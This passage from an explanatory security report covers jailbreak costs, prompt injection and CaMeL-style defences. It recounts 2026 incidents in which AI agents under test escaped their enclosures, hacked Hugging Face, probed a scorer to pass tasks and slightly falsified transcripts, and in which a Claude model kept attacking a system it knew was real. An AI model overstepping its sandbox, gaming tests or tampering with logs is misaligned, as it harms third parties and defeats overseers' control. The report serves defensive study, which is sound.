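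### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Independent testers have also found that protections have improved but remain incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours. If the expert costs $100 an hour, the price of finding a jailbreak rose from about $17 to $700, which would discourage a casual user but not a well-funded group.

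Protection also varies with the type of harmful content. Davies, who works at the institute, found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant than weaker ones, so he credits the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. This supports hardening, since that work appears to make models more resistant, but it also means that nobody should expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

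The effort of getting past a filter matters less if attackers can share what they find, since only one of them has to do the work. A maker that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage that PHP's developers lacked, because an improved filter protects every user at once, without millions of owners having to install it. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't have this advantage, because they cannot update the downloaded copies and whoever runs a copy can leave the filter out.

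Anthropic had to make such an update in the summer of 2026. Amazon had found a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model that was supposed to refuse to search for exploitable flaws, and the US government restricted the model's export. It was unavailable for three weeks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks Amazon's technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure doesn't cover techniques that nobody has found yet. If exactly 1% of attempts got through at random, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 tries, although so many blocked requests should alert the company. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says that the new safety margin also catches some plainly harmless requests. It adds that less capable models could find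 the same security holes, so blocking one model did little to keep attackers from finding them.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier, and the distinction applies here too. A classifier mainly makes attacks tedious, and attackers can use automated tools to reduce the tedium. A classifier may still be very useful against people who jailbreak a model to get help making weapons, because they need many correct answers and the company can watch for repeated attempts.

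Prompt injection favours the attacker, since one success may be enough to steal a mailbox. If a filter stops 99% of injected instructions and an attacker sends the same email to 10,000 people with AI assistants, about 100 of the assistants would obey. The attacker can raise that number by testing emails on their own copy of the assistant and sending only text that works. Anyone who gives a model access to private data therefore has good reason to assume that it will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

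### An email assistant that tolerates a misled model

The alternative is to design the system around the model so that a misled model can do little harm. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed one such design, CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which applies the principle of least privilege to two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper building on CaMeL, describes its parts. One model, the planner, sees the user's request but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to the other model, a quarantined reader that cannot use any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

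Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Find the invoice number in Maria's last email and send it to Tom, our accountant."

1. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches Maria's last email, has the reader extract the invoice number, looks up Tom's address in the user's contacts and sends him the number.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and passes it to the reader, which returns what it takes to be the invoice number.
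3. The interpreter stores the number with two labels. One records that it came from Maria's email, and the other lists who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives a policy the proposed action and the labels on each value. The policy is ordinary code, and it allows or refuses the action.

If Maria's email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the reader may be fooled, but it can only return a value. The planner has already written the program, which has no step that forwards the mailbox, and the reader's output cannot add one.

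The labels also protect the user when a correct plan relies on untrusted data. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the number to the address given in Maria's email. Whoever wrote the email would then choose where the number goes. A policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source, or because the new recipient isn't on the list of permitted readers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an ordinary sandbox cannot distinguish such a message from a legitimate one. If the sandbox permits email at all, private data can leave in a message that looks normal.

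The arrangement resembles OpenSSH's split between worker and monitor. In both, security depends on the part that checks requests, not the part that reads hostile input.

CaMeL makes an assistant somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss could be greater for open-ended requests. If the user says, "Do whatever my manager asks in her email", the planner cannot write the steps without reading the email, and letting the email determine the steps would bring back the original problem.

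### Keeping three abilities apart

A simpler precaution, similar to Chrome's Rule of 2, is to give a model no more than two of untrusted input, private data and the power to act at the same time. An attacker needs all three to steal data, using the untrusted input to reach the model and the model's power to act to send the private data out.

| What the designer withholds | Example | What an attacker could still achieve |
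|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | An assistant that reads only notes the user wrote, and can send email | Little, unless someone else's text gets into the notes |
| Private data | An assistant that reads websites and can post messages, but has no access to the user's files | Unwanted messages, but no stolen secrets |
| The power to act | An assistant that summarises the user's email and can do nothing else | A false or misleading summary |

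The power to act includes more than sending messages. A request for a web page can also carry data out, so a designer who withholds this power must block such requests too.

David C recommends a related rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. A model that reads email from strangers should be able to do only what its owner would let a stranger do. The rule is easy to apply to a public help desk, where each customer may see only their own account, but harder to apply to a personal assistant, which appeals to people mainly because it reads everything and acts on it.

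### What these designs cannot stop

CaMeL cannot verify that a value is true. In the example, a deceptive email could make the reader return the wrong invoice number, and the interpreter would send it to Tom because the user had asked it to send whatever number the email contained. If the task is to pay an invoice, the company could lose money in the same way, because the plan permits the payment and only the account number is fraudulent. A policy could block payments to accounts that aren't on the company's list of suppliers, but someone would have to keep that list accurate.

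Limiting a model's permissions also does not protect users from false summaries. A model that can only summarise email can still tell a user that a contract has no penalty clause when it has one. The user, who has the permissions the model lacks, may then sign the contract.

Somebody also has to write the policies. Policies that are too loose allow the theft they were meant to prevent, but if the assistant constantly asks for approval because they are too strict, users may start approving requests without reading them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises writing the plans in Python, even a restricted form of it, because some of its features make it hard to determine in advance where data may flow.

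CaMeL does not prevent jailbreaks either. It treats the user's request as trusted and protects the user from everyone else, so it offers no protection when the user is the attacker. A maker concerned about both jailbreaks and injected text needs a filter for forbidden requests as well as a design that limits what injected text can do. For actions that cannot be undone, such as a large payment to a new account, the owner can also require an employee to confirm the details by telephone, using a number that did not come from the email.

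## Containing AI agents and protecting the organisations that run them

Firewalls, sandboxes and identity checks mostly guard against people who start outside an organisation and work their way in, but an AI agent starts inside. It is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and work on a task for hours. Developers test new agents before anyone knows what they can do, often in their own research systems. An agent that is good at finding flaws may find some in the sandbox around it, and could use them without any hostile goal if its task were easier to complete outside the sandbox.

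### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which a model is given a vulnerability and must write a working exploit for it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to see what the models could do without them. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of what followed to an internal research model it had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

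Without the filters, safety depended on isolation. Each run had its own enclosure with no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software from a shared internal package store, but OpenAI meant to keep them from communicating with one another. Agents got past both restrictions. They reached the internet on 8 July and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities over the following days.

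The agents' main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one such process to administrator-level control in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

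Two staff members from METR, which tests AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

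The agents were trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. According to OpenAI, the agents went looking for the solutions online. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to calculate the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

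METR's findings have limits. It relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published version, although METR stands by its conclusions. The reviewers concentrated on 7 to 13 July and covered earlier events only briefly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives those dates as their entire remit.

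The number of agents made isolation much harder. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose 20,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 86%, and that agent could share its method with the rest on a shared message board. Making each agent less likely to try would greatly reduce this risk. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. If each agent's chance of finding a way out fell a hundredfold, the 86% in this example would fall to 2%.

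### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own technical report gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
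| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have had administrator control of the package store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
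| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity in OpenAI's own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and stops the test |

Detection worked on 27 June, but the people who received the alert let the test continue. In early July OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet within two days. The patched service still had other flaws, and the agents could still reach it.

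Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before hearing from OpenAI. Six days after the attack ended, an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to the cause. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down the family of research models and locked away their weights, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

Since then OpenAI has extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitoring detects something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the presumption that applied on 27 June. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it designed the system knowing what had happened,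 so the system's performance in the next incident will be a fairer test.

Agents, like human intruders, may try to falsify logs. OpenAI saw no case where agents' attempts at tampering affected the logs its monitors read. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though these transcripts may not be the same records as the logs OpenAI's monitors read.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

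OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. In six of them, a model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these six runs into three incidents, the earliest from April.

An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. The models therefore did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet. They entered the organisations' systems by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

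The most serious incident, in Anthropic's view, involved Claude Opus 4.7. The model's fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued even after recognising that the system was real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. A newer research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

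Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. That explanation fits the first part of each run better than the later part of the Opus 4.7 runs. The newer model's decision to stop is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

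Both companies had assumed their tests were isolated. OpenAI's agents discovered flaws in its isolation, while in Anthropic's case a connection was open from the start. A developer has to check for both problems, but an open connection is much easier to check for. Before each test, an ordinary program inside the enclosure can try to contact outside addresses, and the test should begin only if every attempt fails.

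### Training without the internet

After the July incident, OpenAI began designing its research systems on the assumption that an attacker may already control any one enclosure, service or machine. It now runs risky code in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and blocks their network access at two independent levels. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

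The first version of these defences failed too. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration mistake to escape again, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for two more hours until people intervened. That is a large part of the 13 hours the agents had needed to take control at Hugging Face.

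In October OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). They train instead on an "offline world" of stored web pages. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*, Anthropic doubts that this can work for everything, because it considers complicated web research hard to simulate faithfully and training systems difficult and expensive to isolate. If Anthropic is right, developers will be tempted to reopen the connection for the tasks where realism matters most.

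OpenAI tested the new enclosure by telling teams of agents to look for weaknesses in it. In a carefully worded statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". They did find zero-days, ways out of virtual machines, and a hidden way to communicate through the hardware. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October.

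The exercise is good evidence about models like those that did the searching, but training is meant to produce a more capable model, which may find what they missed. OpenAI has reserved computing power to repeat the search continuously, which gives it some protection as long as the models in training are not much more capable than the models doing the testing.

OpenAI also made these searches part of its safety cases for deciding whether training and testing can go ahead. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For AI training, the argument has to cover both how well the enclosure would hold and how soon staff would notice and stop an escape.

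The developer needs to make such an argument before training begins, and to revise it as the model improves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the July attack, so a review just before release would not have caught the danger.

A safety case that a company writes and approves itself depends on the company's candour. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. A company spokesman told CBS News that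 the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

### Stolen models

An intruder in a developer's systems, whether a person or an agent, may be able to reach the files that hold a model's weights. As with an open-weight model, anyone who has a copy can run it without the developer's filters or train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

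RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. It defines five security levels by the type of attacker a developer could probably withstand at each one.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
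| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth security level yet, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND set its attacker budgets before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work, so the same defences may now stop fewer attackers.

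Outsiders cannot easily tell where each developer stands on this scale, because the companies' documents record the security they aimed for rather than what they achieved. Many developers set goals in frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models acceptable. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy recommended RAND's second level for several dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections against criminal groups and most other attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that targeted it specifically.

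Preparing for a breach usually includes preparing to recover from it. Maersk reinstalled its servers, website owners could replace their keys after Heartbleed, and Hugging Face changed its stolen credentials. A developer whose model weights are stolen has no equivalent remedy, because it cannot patch the thief's copy, switch it off or get it back. Even if the developer discovers the theft a day later, the copy is just as useful to the thief.

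The harm from a stolen model depends on which other models are publicly available. If anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, the thief has gained little. If the public models are a year behind, the thief gains roughly a year's lead, which could matter a great deal for a model that can write exploits or help make biological weapons.

For weights, assuming breach therefore means preventing an intruder who is already on the network from getting them out. The size of the files helps. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing data to one gigabyte an hour, the same theft takes about 42 days, and monitoring with a 10% chance of noticing it each day would miss it about 1% of the time. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. They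 work only if they apply to every route out, and they must still let the system send answers to its users.

Keeping fewer copies of a model's weights reduces the risk of theft. The usual advice is to back data up in case it is destroyed, but each copy is another place to steal it from. If weights are stored at 20 sites, and each has an independent 1% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 18%. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. A developer can also plant decoy files that no legitimate program would open, so that anyone who opens one sets off an alarm before reaching the real weights.

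The same reasoning applies to other losses that nobody can reverse. A hospital can replace a stolen password, but it cannot make a patient's medical history secret again. Backups and practised recovery suit systems that an owner can rebuild. If exposing a secret would do lasting harm, the owner has to stop it from getting out or avoid keeping it. Hospitals can delete records they no longer need and are not required to keep, and AI developers can delete experimental models, including forgotten ones that are still running.
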